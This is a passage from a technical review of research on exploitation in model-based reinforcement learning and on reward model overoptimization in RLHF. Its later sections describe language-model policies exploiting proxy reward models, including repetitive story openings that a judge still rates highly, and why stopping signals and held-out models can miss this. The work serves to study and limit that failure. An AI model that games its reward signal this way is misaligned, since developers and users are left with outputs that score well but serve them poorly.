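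Not all of these failures were due to exploitation. In several of the failed tasks, the critic's estimates were far too low rather than too high, and giving MBPO exact dynamics didn't consistently bring it up to SAC's level. The failures also don't apply to every method that trains on predictions. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil note that DreamerV3, which trains a policy on imagined trajectories in a compressed representation of the environment, learns very efficiently on the same suite.

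The problem went unnoticed for about five years. By late 2024, roughly a thousand papers had cited MBPO, but Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found only two that had tested it on the DeepMind Control Suite. Part of the reason was the computing time required. They estimate that one of their figures would have taken over 100 GPU-days with the original code, compared with about 4 using their faster version.

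A follow-up paper, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025), fixes much of the problem with two changes to the algorithm. The revised version beats SAC on every task tested from the suite except the two hopper tasks. The paper attributes the failures partly to the model's unreliable predictions for actions other than the recorded ones, even though its one-step error looked low. Even one-step rollouts are exposed to this kind of error, because they start from real states but use actions chosen by the current policy.

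### Cutting rollouts off where the model is uncertain

A fixed *k* is the same for every starting state, but five steps may be safe from a state the robot visits constantly and too many from one it has visited once. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues, 2024) proposes MACURA, an algorithm that continues each rollout until the model becomes too uncertain.

MACURA measures uncertainty by how much the networks in the ensemble disagree. At each simulated step, every network predicts a normal distribution for the next state, and the algorithm averages a measure of distance over all pairs of these distributions. The measure is a variant of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence, that is quick to compute for normal distributions. If this average is below a threshold κ, MACURA keeps the simulated transition and continues. Otherwise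 it discards the transition and ends the rollout.

The threshold adjusts during training. Each round runs many rollouts in parallel, and the algorithm finds the 95th percentile of their disagreement after the first step. It averages this value over all rounds so far and multiplies the average by a scaling factor ξ. For example, if ξ is 1 and the percentiles in the first three rounds are 10, 8 and 6, the threshold is 8. A rollout with disagreements of 3, 5 and 9 then contributes two transitions before it stops.

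MACURA also caps rollouts at 10 steps, and it makes fewer policy updates when uncertainty stops rollouts early and leaves less simulated data. If the store of simulated transitions is half full, MACURA makes half the maximum number of updates.

The theorem behind MACURA compares a policy's return in simulated rollouts, η̃[π], with its return η[π] in rollouts of the same kind in the real environment. Both start from the same states and stop when either trajectory leaves the region where the model is accurate. The result is

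η[π] ≥ η̃[π] − 2r_max × Σ_t γ^t (t + 1) Δp, with t running from 0 to the last step T

where Δp is the largest total variation distance between the model's prediction and the real transition anywhere in that region. With r_max = 1, γ = 0.99 and Δp = 0.01, the penalty for a ten-step rollout is about 1.0, and the largest possible return over those steps is 9.6. For 20 steps, the penalty rises to 3.7. This growth is the reason Frauenknecht and colleagues kept a cap on rollout length even though they also limit the error at each step.

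These numbers look much better than the penalties in MBPO's theorems because the guarantee covers much less. It applies only to the rewards within a rollout, but the policy also depends on the critic's estimate of everything after the rollout. The guarantee also has the same problem with total variation in deterministic simulators, where any slight prediction error counts as the largest possible error.

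Unlike the theorem, the practical algorithm checks only whether the simulated trajectory leaves the accurate region, because it can't observe when the real one would. It also replaces the true error with the networks' disagreement, which assumes that networks that agree are right. The threshold is relative to the model's own uncertainty, so if ξ is 1 and that uncertainty is steady from round to round, about 95% of first steps pass, however poor the model is overall.

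On the MuJoCo tasks, MACURA learned substantially faster than MBPO in most cases, especially with the Ant and Humanoid robots, and its final performance often matched or exceeded SAC's. The comparison with MBPO wasn't entirely even, because in the main experiment MACURA added random noise to its real actions to explore and MBPO did not. When Frauenknecht and colleagues removed this noise on Humanoid, MACURA did substantially worse, so some of its advantage came from collecting better data.

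Their tests on Humanoid also suggest that no constant threshold would have worked. The adaptive threshold started high, when rough data was enough to learn a first policy, and fell as the policy needed more precise predictions. Fixing it at 300 or 150 made training unstable, though at different stages, and the researchers attribute the instability to exploitation.

MACURA reduces tuning but doesn't eliminate it. The cap of 10 steps and the 95th percentile stayed the same for all tasks, but ξ had to be tuned for each one. A designer can't simply choose the lowest, most cautious ξ, because training on Humanoid became unstable when ξ was too low as well as when it was too high. When ξ was too high, the policy exploited the model. Frauenknecht and colleagues suspect that a low ξ leaves such a narrow range of simulated data that the critic overfits to it.

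How well the cut-off works depends on whether disagreement reveals the errors that a policy exploits. Lu and colleagues tested this for several measures, though not for the one in MACURA. They trained policies without any penalty, selected those whose return the model overestimated most, and compared the ensemble's uncertainty with its true error along their trajectories. For one of the best measures, the rank correlation on HalfCheetah was 0.61, down from 0.82 on data from other recorded policies, while on Hopper it stayed at 0.79. Uncertainty was therefore informative on both robots, but on HalfCheetah it was less reliable for the policies that exploited the model, which is where a designer would need it most.

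Limits based on uncertainty also fail on some of the tasks where MBPO does. *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* reports the same failures in two related algorithms that filter, penalize or reject uncertain predictions, and the paper's changes to MBPO restored their performance too. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) relies on uncertainty even more heavily. It removes the cap on rollout length and stops rollouts only where the model is uncertain.

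### Learned simulators for robots

Work on more realistic robots uses some of the same methods. For example, Zhou and colleagues trained a robot arm using restarts from recorded states.

*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) applies an uncertainty cut-off earlier, while the simulator is training. A simulator of the ANYmal D robot trains on its own multi-step predictions, and the method ends these training rollouts according to the simulator's uncertainty. In the paper's example, this simulator and a baseline with a fixed horizon both followed the robot's true movements for 32 steps. The baseline's predictions then collapsed, while the adaptive simulator's predictions remained coherent for 160 steps.

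Policies trained in the two simulators showed no clear difference, though the paper's stated aim was to improve the simulator rather than policy training. In both simulators, a stronger penalty on uncertainty narrowed the gap between the imagined return and the return under more realistic dynamics. Without the penalty, the policy earned more imagined reward but spent more time in states where the simulator was uncertain. The penalty was therefore still needed despite much better long-range predictions.

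## Experiments: when short rollouts cause value overestimation

A shorter rollout reduces the opportunities for dynamics-model error, but it requires the critic to estimate more of the return. With γ = 0.99 and a constant reward, five simulated steps account for about 5% of the discounted return, and the critic estimates the other 95%. Shortening the rollout therefore increases the effect of any error in the critic's estimate.

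### Hallucinated values

*Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2020; first titled *Hallucinating Value*) is an early account of how the critic's estimate can go wrong. It studies Dyna methods, which train a critic on both real and simulated transitions, as MBPO does. If the model predicts a state that the agent can never reach, no real experience corrects the critic there, so the critic's value for that state depends on the network's initial weights and on how it generalizes from other states. Bootstrapping then copies this arbitrary value into the estimates for real states. The paper calls such values hallucinated, as well as the values of states that the agent can reach but rarely visits.

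The researchers isolated the effect in BorderWorld, a grid where the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the middle and nothing elsewhere, and can't enter the cells along the border. They used a model that was perfect except that it could predict moves into the border, and they gave every state an initial value of 1. Agents that bootstrapped from simulated states came to prefer walking into the border to walking towards the goal, and their learning stalled early in runs of 250,000 steps.

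The paper's remedy runs the model backwards. Starting from a real state, the model predicts which state and action might have come before it, then extends the chain further into the past. The target for each predicted state is the sum of the rewards along the chain plus the critic's value at the real state where the chain began, so the critic never bootstraps from a simulated state. This version didn't get stuck in BorderWorld, and it did best on Catcher and Puddleworld, two small benchmark tasks where the researchers learned the model from data instead of planting an error in it. The three versions that bootstrapped from simulated states did worse there than Q-learning, which uses no model. But on Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, two of those three beat Q-learning, so the harm depends on the task.

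### States that rollouts reach only at the last step

In BorderWorld, the problem comes from an error in the model. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) showed that a similar problem can arise even when the model is perfect. In the paper's offline setting, every rollout starts from a recorded state and lasts *k* steps. A state exactly *k* steps from the nearest recorded state can therefore be reached only at the last step of a rollout, whatever the policy does. The paper calls these edge-of-reach states.

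A corridor with numbered positions makes a simple example (not from the paper). Each action moves the agent one position left or right. Reaching position 0 earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and all other moves earn nothing. The recorded data cover positions 0 to 2, the rollout length *k* is 2, and the model is exact. Consider two rollouts:

- 1 → 2 → 3
- 2 → 3 → 4

Bootstrapping updates the critic only at the state where a transition starts. One rollout ends at position 3, but the other continues from it, so the critic still updates its value there. No transition starts at position 4, so its value is used in the target for position 3 but receives no updates of its own. Sims and colleagues call this "bootstrapping from the void".

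Suppose the untrained network gives position 4 a value of 5, when the correct value is 0.97. Moving right from position 3 then appears to be worth 0.99 × 5 = 4.95, and moving right from position 2 about 4.90. Moving left from position 2 leads to the real reward in two steps and is worth only 0.99. The policy therefore walks away from the only reward in the corridor, even though every simulated transition and reward was correct. More rollouts of the same length can't help, because none of them continues past position 4. If the network had given position 4 a value of −5 instead, the policy would have turned left and the error would have done no harm.

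With a neural network, the error can also grow. Updating the value at position 3 also shifts the value at position 4, because the same weights produce both. If the value at position 4 always stayed 2% higher than the value at position 3, each update would multiply the value at position 3 by 0.99 × 1.02, or about 1.01, so that value would double roughly every 70 updates.

Sims and colleagues reproduced this failure on a flat plane, where each action adds to the agent's position. They used the exact dynamics, with rollouts of 10 steps instead of the full episode's 30. The return rose during the first 25 epochs of training. The policy then began to move toward places where the critic had little training, and after about 160 epochs it was reaching edge-of-reach states. The critic's values grew without limit, and the final policy headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of the reward.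 The failure disappeared when the researchers supplied correct values for the edge-of-reach states alone, which changed the values of only 0.4% of the states in training.

### Replacing the learned model with the true one

The main test used D4RL, a standard collection of recorded data from simulated robots. Scores run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert, and can go slightly higher. Sims and colleagues started from MOBILE, a leading offline method that, like MOPO, combines short rollouts with a penalty on model uncertainty. They replaced the learned dynamics with the true dynamics and left the rest of the procedure unchanged.

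The scores should have risen if model error were the only problem, but the score on Hopper medium-expert, a dataset that mixes data from a mediocre policy and an expert, fell from 112.6 to 6.1. On the corresponding dataset for Walker2d, a two-legged robot, it fell from 115.2 to 7.7. The score on HalfCheetah medium barely changed, from 74.6 to 72.2.

Replacing the learned model with an exact one also removes MOBILE's penalty, because an exact model has no uncertainty, and nothing then limits the critic's values. The same procedure without a penalty also fails with a learned model. On Walker2d medium-expert, the critic's values grew exponentially and passed 10¹⁰. A more accurate model is therefore not harmful in itself, but using one with MOBILE removes a penalty that had been preventing a failure that model error did not cause. Other methods that rely only on model uncertainty for their pessimism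 have the same weakness.

The simulated rewards are also evidence against model error as the explanation. To produce values around 10¹⁰ with γ = 0.99, the model would have had to predict rewards of about 10⁸ per step. On Walker2d medium-expert, the predicted rewards averaged 3.96, the same as the true ones. On the two other datasets that Sims and colleagues checked, the predictions were slightly too low.

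Short rollouts can therefore move exploitation from the dynamics model to the critic. The policy has few false model predictions to exploit, but it can still exploit errors in the critic's estimate of the return after the last predicted step. Extreme overestimates are easy to notice without knowing the true return. If no reward exceeds 10 and γ is 0.99, no return can exceed 1,000, so any higher estimate is wrong. This bound doesn't reveal smaller errors, such as an estimate of 400 when the correct value is 300.

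### Making the critic pessimistic

Sims and colleagues propose Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL), which keeps the short rollouts and applies pessimism to the critic instead of the model. It trains several critics, usually 10, and uses the lowest of their estimates in each training target. Where the critics have trained on similar data, their estimates are similar, so taking the minimum changes little. At edge-of-reach states the estimates tend to differ more, and the minimum is low. If ten critics gave position 4 in the corridor values between −3 and 5, the target would use −3 and the policy would turn left. An extra term in the training objective keeps the critics from becoming too similar.

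On the flat plane, RAVL worked about as well as supplying the correct values. On D4RL, it scored well with both learned and true dynamics:

| Dataset | MOBILE, learned dynamics | No penalty, true dynamics | RAVL, learned dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
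| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |
| Average | 96.7 | 38.5 | 93.8 | 96.0 |

RAVL doesn't beat MOBILE when both use learned dynamics. Its advantage is that it keeps working when the model improves, though with some retuning. Sims and colleagues chose the weight of the term that keeps the critics different separately for the learned and the true dynamics, and the values differ on six of the nine datasets. In their own test on HalfCheetah mixed, changing this weight moved the score between 61.7 and 74.9, although they describe the method as insensitive to it.

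If untrained critic values are the problem, RAVL should help most when the recorded data cover few states. Results on a version of the benchmark that uses camera images give some support for this. RAVL beat the standard method on all four narrower datasets (medium and medium-expert) but did worse on both mixed ones. The overall score rose only slightly, from 35.5 to 37.6, and results varied a lot between training runs.

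Sims and colleagues also suggest that earlier penalties worked because edge-of-reach states tend to lie far from the recorded data, where the dynamics model is uncertain too. On three datasets, the correlation between a standard model-uncertainty penalty and disagreement among RAVL's critics was between 0.27 and 0.49. A penalty on model uncertainty can therefore catch some of the critic's errors, but not reliably.

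### Using longer rollouts instead

A designer can also reduce the critic's influence by making rollouts longer. NEUBAY, the algorithm in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, does this without penalizing uncertain predictions. It trains 100 dynamics models on the same data and draws one for each rollout. The policy has a memory, so it can use what happens during an episode to learn which model best matches its surroundings and adapt its actions.

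To see why rollout length matters, follow the bootstrapped targets along a rollout of length *k*. The target for the first state uses the value of the second, which in turn depends on the value of the third, and so on. Substituting each value into the one before gives what the paper calls an H-step target (here with *k* in place of H):

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(k−1) r_k + γ^k Q(s_k, a_k)

The model supplies the *k* rewards and the critic supplies the last term. If the critic's estimate at the last state is wrong by ε, this adds at most γ^k ε to the error at the first state. With γ = 0.99, that is 95% of ε for five steps, 53% for 64, and 0.6% for 512. Longer rollouts also reduce the share of transitions that lead to a state on which the critic wasn't trained. Every transition in a one-step rollout is its last, compared with one in 64 for a 64-step rollout.

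Longer rollouts add model error, which this calculation leaves out. The paper's bound compares the critic's estimate with the policy's value in the learned model, not in the real environment, so the critic's estimate could be exact under the bound even if the model is badly wrong. The best rollout length depends on both errors, and is longer when the dynamics model is more accurate and shorter when the critic is.

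Like MACURA, NEUBAY stops a rollout when the models' disagreement exceeds a threshold, but its rollouts can otherwise run for a full episode. The threshold is a percentile of the disagreement measured on the recorded data. If simulated steps resembled recorded ones and were independent of each other, a threshold at the 90th percentile would end a rollout after about 10 steps on average, and one at the 99th percentile after about 100. The loosest setting puts the threshold at the maximum disagreement in the recorded data.

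The researchers varied this threshold on the D4RL locomotion tasks and on AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze:

| Threshold (percentile) | Locomotion, average of 12 datasets | AntMaze, average of 4 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 100th | 80.1 | 43.2 |
| 99.9th | 69.6 | 35.8 |
| 99th | 45.1 | 38.4 |
| 90th | 22.5 | 32.7 |

At the loosest setting, rollouts were far longer than in most earlier methods. The 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps in 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes. At the tightest setting, scores fell to 5 or below on 16 datasets across all the benchmarks. In these failed runs, the critic's estimates were far above the returns the policies achieved, as the theory predicts.

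However, the comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the threshold. The researchers tuned NEUBAY's other settings at the loosest threshold and kept them fixed when they tightened it, so the settings were never tuned for short rollouts. Long rollouts also required a better model. In an illustrative test on HalfCheetah, predictions diverged after about 10 steps without layer normalization, which limits the size of a network's internal signals.

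NEUBAY scores below the best offline baselines on both locomotion and AntMaze. On the locomotion datasets, it averages 80.1, compared with 83.6 for the strongest baseline. On the six AntMaze datasets, it averages 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best model-based baseline. The researchers attribute this partly to narrow data and to contacts between the robot and its surroundings, which make the dynamics hard to learn. The AntMaze scores depend much less on the threshold, so overestimation from short rollouts can't be the main difficulty there.

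Pessimism remains useful on some datasets. Adding a penalty on model uncertainty to NEUBAY raised its score on Hopper medium from 54.2 to 105.8. However, a small penalty made almost no difference to the locomotion average, and a large one lowered it. The paper also discusses ADM-v2, which simulates whole episodes. With a strong penalty, ADM-v2 benefited most from long rollouts, but with a light one, very long rollouts could reduce its performance.

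NEUBAY also needs tuning for each dataset. The researchers chose the learning rate of the policy's memory and the proportion of real data in training by testing the policy in the true environment. The methods they compared it with were tuned the same way, so the ranking is reasonably fair, but a designer who has only recorded data can't tune this way and may get lower scores.

### What new data can correct

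RAVL and NEUBAY use fixed datasets, while MBPO collects new real data that can correct the critic as well as the dynamics model. In the corridor, the inflated value of position 4 would lead the policy to walk there. Later rollouts would then start from position 4, so the critic would finally update its value. This may partly explain why MBPO did well on Hopper even with one-step rollouts.

Sims and colleagues leave this setting to future work, but Aminmansour and colleagues ran a related experiment in which they retrained the dynamics model every 32 steps on data the agent collected as it learned. The versions that bootstrapped from simulated states still generally did worse than the backward version and did not improve on Q-learning, although the differences were smaller on Cartpole. Retraining takes time to remove an error, and the researchers expect that a model may become less accurate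 in one region as it improves in another.

New data are also less likely to correct values that are too low. If a large reward lay at position 5 in the corridor but the critic undervalued position 4, the policy would turn left and never collect the data needed to correct the mistake. Such underestimates may explain some of MBPO's failures on the DeepMind Control Suite, where Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found critics whose values were far too low.

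Overestimation depends heavily on how many times the critic is updated before new data arrive. On the flat plane, the return rose for about 25 epochs before the critic's errors made it collapse. A cap on training steps could have prevented this without changing the rollout length, if the designer had known where to set it.

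## Experiments: varying training steps and n against a known true reward

To find the best number of training steps or samples, a researcher has to measure the true reward repeatedly as optimization proceeds, which is expensive with human judgments. If labelers prefer a policy's answers to a baseline 60% of the time at one checkpoint and 57% at the next, it takes roughly 2,000 judgments per checkpoint to distinguish that difference from chance, and a full curve needs many checkpoints.

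Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. In their experiments, the score from this "gold" model is the true reward by definition. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, set aside 10% of the comparisons for testing, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-*n* or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxies to imitate the real setting, where human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture fully.

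This design measures how far a proxy departs from its labels but not how far the labels depart from what people want, which Gao and colleagues name as its main limitation. The labels are also unrealistically clean, because the answer with the higher gold score is always marked as preferred.

### The fitted curves

Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one. The initial policy has an average gold score of 0. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gold score *R*:

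best-of-*n*: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α measures how quickly the true reward rises at first and β how strongly the curve bends downwards. Both depend on the proxy and on the optimization method. The researchers chose the formulas by trying several rather than deriving them from theory, and the one for reinforcement learning can't be right near *d* = 0, where its slope is infinite. They chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted the results of a new experiment with up to 60,000 samples well.

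The true reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-*n*, the slope is α − 2βd, so the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1).

The following example uses invented coefficients, with α = 1 throughout. The last column follows from the formula for the KL divergence of best-of-*n*.

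| β | True reward at the peak | KL at the peak | Best *n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 4 nats | 147 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 6.25 nats | 1,400 |
| 0.125 | 2.00 | 16 nats | 24 million |

Halving β doubles the reward at the peak but raises the best *n* by five orders of magnitude. Even a modest improvement in the proxy, from β = 0.25 to 0.2, makes the best *n* almost ten times as large. An *n* tuned for one proxy is therefore far below the best *n* for a slightly better one.

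Choosing the wrong *n* reduces the true reward less than one might expect from these numbers, because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of *n*. With β = 0.25, drawing 1,400 samples instead of 147 lowers the true reward from 1 to 0.94. If the proxy improves to β = 0.125 but *n* stays at 147, the reward is 1.5 instead of the possible 2. Canceling the whole gain with the worst of the three proxies would take 24 million samples, and nobody draws that many for one answer. With a good proxy, the compute needed for sampling limits *n* long before overoptimization does.

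Misjudging the number of training steps loses more reward than misjudging n. In a run without a KL penalty, *d* grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Under the reinforcement learning formula, a run *c* times as long as the best one therefore reaches c(1 − ln c) times the peak reward, whatever the values of α and β. Training for half as long as the best run gives 85% of the peak reward, training for twice as long gives 61%, and training for 2.7 times as long gives none. A designer who is unsure where the peak lies should therefore err toward stopping early.

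The best number of steps also depends on the proxy. With α = 1, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.25 makes that number 7.4 times as large.

### Proxy size, data and policy size

Larger proxies gave higher true reward and less overoptimization. For best-of-*n*, both coefficients changed smoothly with the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the same α worked for every proxy, so only β changed. Because these trends are regular, the curves can be fitted on a few small proxies and used to predict the peak for a larger one. That could replace part of the search for a new limit, but fitting the curves requires the gold score.

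More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Proxies trained on fewer did little better than chance, regardless of model size. Training four times on the same comparisons did not improve the gold score, while training on four times as many different comparisons improved it substantially. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the true rewards of all possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With *M* comparisons and a KL limit of *K*, they prove that the average gain over the reference policy is at most

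σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where *p* is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The part with *M* comes from counting. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* responses, and the data say nothing about any others. About 2*pM* of those responses are relevant to the prompt, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of 2*pM* random draws. The highest of many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

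To test this, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they drew up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts and recorded the highest average gold score at any *n*. For the smallest proxy, the proposed formula, based on √(log M), explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0% for a formula based on log M, 80% for √M and 57% for M. The experiment therefore shows that returns from data diminish quickly, but it doesn't firmly establish that the formula needs the square root.

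Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL limit should grow in line with log(*pM*). For best-of-*n*, where KL is close to ln *n* − 1, this means *n* should grow in proportion to the number of comparisons, which would give designers a rule for retuning *n* when the data change. But the main experiments tested the height of the peak rather than the *n* at which it occurs, and designers can't measure *p* directly.

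Experiments have produced conflicting results on the effect of policy size. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with a higher true reward and gained less from optimization, but the KL at which true reward peaked and the gap between proxy and true reward were almost the same for both.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that larger policies overoptimized less. Direct alignment algorithms train the policy on pairs of answers without a separate reward model, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. A setting controls how closely the policy stays to the reference policy. The researchers used three such algorithms to train policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to write summaries, and had GPT-4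 compare the results with summaries from the dataset. Performance rose and then fell as KL increased. The smallest policy began to decline almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under one of the three algorithms. Because the policy also serves as the reward model in these methods, a larger policy is also a larger proxy, which may explain the difference from Gao and colleagues' result.

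In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found a case where larger policies peaked sooner. They trained policies to write stories using online direct preference optimization (DPO), in which the current policy writes two stories, a judge picks the better one, and the policy trains on that choice. The judges were language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, trained to reproduce the verdicts of a 32-billion-parameter gold judge. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and others gave only the verdict.

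With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest policies were still near their best when the runs ended at about 460 steps. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked near step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter one near step 130. A developer who tuned a step cap on the 4-billion-parameter policy and used it for the 8-billion-parameter one would have trained about 190 steps past the peak. Gao and colleagues measured the peak in KL and Raychev and colleagues in steps, so the results don't directly conflict. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the larger policy had a lower KL after the same number of steps, which suggests that the earlier peak isn't explained by larger policies moving further with each step.

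### Early stopping or a KL penalty

Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty to the reward produced no better a policy than early stopping. Designers often add the penalty hoping for an improvement, because it discourages changes that add distance from the initial policy without much reward. At any given KL, penalized runs had a higher proxy score than unpenalized runs but the same gold score. The penalty caused the policy's distance from the initial policy to level off, and the gold score settled at the value an unpenalized run had when it passed that distance.

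In replies to a post about the paper by its first author (username leogao), the researchers said they were less confident in this result than in others. They had seen it in other environments too, but some training settings had given a different one. A reader pointed out that the two methods must produce different policies, since their proxy scores differ, and that these policies merely get equal scores from the gold model. The reply suggested that a penalized run takes many more steps to reach the same KL, and that something in those extra steps may raise the proxy score without any benefit.

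Even if the two methods reach the same true reward, they differ in how much the stopping step matters. An unpenalized run continues past the best point unless the designer stops it at the right step. A run with a strong enough penalty stays near one distance, so the exact step matters less. The designer still has to choose the penalty's strength, and a cautious choice can greatly reduce the true reward. Raychev and colleagues tried five values of β, which sets the penalty's strength, in online DPO with a verdict-only judge. The weakest setting, 0.002, gave the highest gold Elo rating (calculated from pairwise comparisons, as in chess), 1,122, compared with 357 for the strongest, 0.1. No tested value was weak enough to show where weakening the penalty further would start to do harm.

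Because reinforcement learning uses so much more KL than best-of-*n*, a KL limit tuned for one won't work for the other. The two methods look much more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score instead of KL. Reinforcement learning initially needs a higher proxy score to reach the same gold score as best-of-*n*, but its gold score peaks higher. A limit on the proxy score might therefore transfer between optimizers better than a limit on KL, although not perfectly.

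### What signal chose the stopping point

Gao and colleagues located the peak by measuring the gold score on runs that had already passed it. Aouad and colleagues chose the best *n* for each proxy using gold scores on the same prompts on which they report the gain. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4's verdicts to compare checkpoints, and Raychev and colleagues used their gold judge every 10 steps. None of these four experiments tested a step count or an *n* fixed in advance. They show how much a well-chosen limit can gain, but not that a developer can find that limit without access to the true reward.

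Stopping training at the right time can raise the gold rating considerably. In one comparison by Raychev and colleagues, a policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge peaked at a gold rating of 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460. A policy trained with the same model as judge, but without judge training, was at 542 at that step. In this comparison, stopping at the right time made more difference than training the judge.

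Rafailov and colleagues looked for an easier-to-obtain signal of policy quality in the training statistics. With weak constraints, most of their runs did best after training on only a quarter of the dataset. Neither the training loss nor the policy's accuracy at picking the preferred answer had a clear relationship with quality among policies of the same size, so a developer monitoring the loss would not have noticed this peak. Early stopping in supervised learning ordinarily relies on a held-out loss that rises when a model overfits, but no such warning appeared in these runs.

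A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set is no better a guide. The reasoning judges of Raychev and colleagues were more accurate on held-out story pairs than the verdict-only judges at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with the verdict-only judges reached a higher peak, and they lost less between the peak and the end of training (60 rating points on average, compared with 130). In another test, a reasoning judge trained for 250 steps produced a better policy than the final version did, although it was less accurate (79.2% compared with 82.3%). The two kinds of judge were trained differently, so these results don't show that reasoning itself was the problem.

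Reward model tests may predict overoptimization better when they use a wider range of answers. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) ran best-of-*n* with up to 1,024 samples on 14 openly available reward models for mathematics, with answer correctness as the true reward. They fitted Gao and colleagues' curve and measured overoptimization as the area between the proxy and true-reward curves, relative to the area under the true-reward curve. Scores on a standard test that pairs one human solution with one wrong answer from GPT-4 explained only 3% of the variation in this measure between reward models. Scores on a test that compares three correct and three wrong answers from randomly chosen models explained 94%.

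A developer could learn from a test like this that a new reward model needs a tighter limit, but not what that limit should be. Kim and colleagues used more than 500,000 model evaluations per reward model to measure overoptimization directly.

### Held-out reward models

When a task has no correct answers, a developer can keep one reward model out of training and stop when the score it gives the policy starts to fall. The policy never trains against this held-out model, so it has little opportunity to exploit that model's particular errors. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest held-out score still optimizes for that score, but far less than training on it would.

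The held-out model can't detect errors it shares with the training proxy. If both overvalue length, both scores keep rising as the answers grow too long. Gao and colleagues mention correlation between reward models as one reason their synthetic results might not carry over to real ones. The ensemble test of Kurutach and colleagues had the same weakness.

In one configuration tested by Raychev and colleagues, 94% of the stories from a policy at its peak gold rating began with the same line. The gold judge still rated these stories highly, although a reader who saw several of them might not. The researchers then used a larger judge, with 235 billion parameters, to compare stories from policies trained with verdict-only and reasoning judges. It chose the verdict-only group in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to confirm the gold judge's ranking. The gold judge was itself a verdict-only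 model from the same family as the proxies, so it may share some of their preferences, and a stopping point based on its ratings would reflect any errors in them.

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) limit the proxy scores themselves. They study policies trained on several reward models at once, each covering a different aspect of quality. Raising a reward model's score improves the output only up to a threshold. The thresholds have to be found for all the reward models together, because correlation between the models changes the thresholds.

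Training then becomes a constrained problem, in which the policy should reach each threshold without exceeding it. The method gives each reward model a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, that changes during training to keep the scores within their useful ranges. The developer can therefore keep training on other aspects when the score on one is already high, which a single cap on training steps would prevent.

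The method still requires finding the thresholds. Moskovitz and colleagues developed a version that searches for them during a single training run, which saves computation, but the search needs an evaluation score to compare candidates. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) used the method as a baseline with one reward model. To choose the threshold, the researchers trained several policies without a KL penalty, plotted their proxy scores against their gold-model scores, and used the most conservative threshold from these runs.

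### Retraining the reward model between rounds

Researchers can also use new human judgments to retrain the reward model on the current policy's outputs, then continue training the policy. Each round starts with policy outputs close to the reward model's new training data, so the policy can change more in total before its outputs become unlike that data.

Gao and colleagues used their fitted curve to predict the benefit. Suppose the policy covers a total distance *d* in *k* equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If distances add up across rounds and every reward model has the same α and β, each round adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). The total is

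R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

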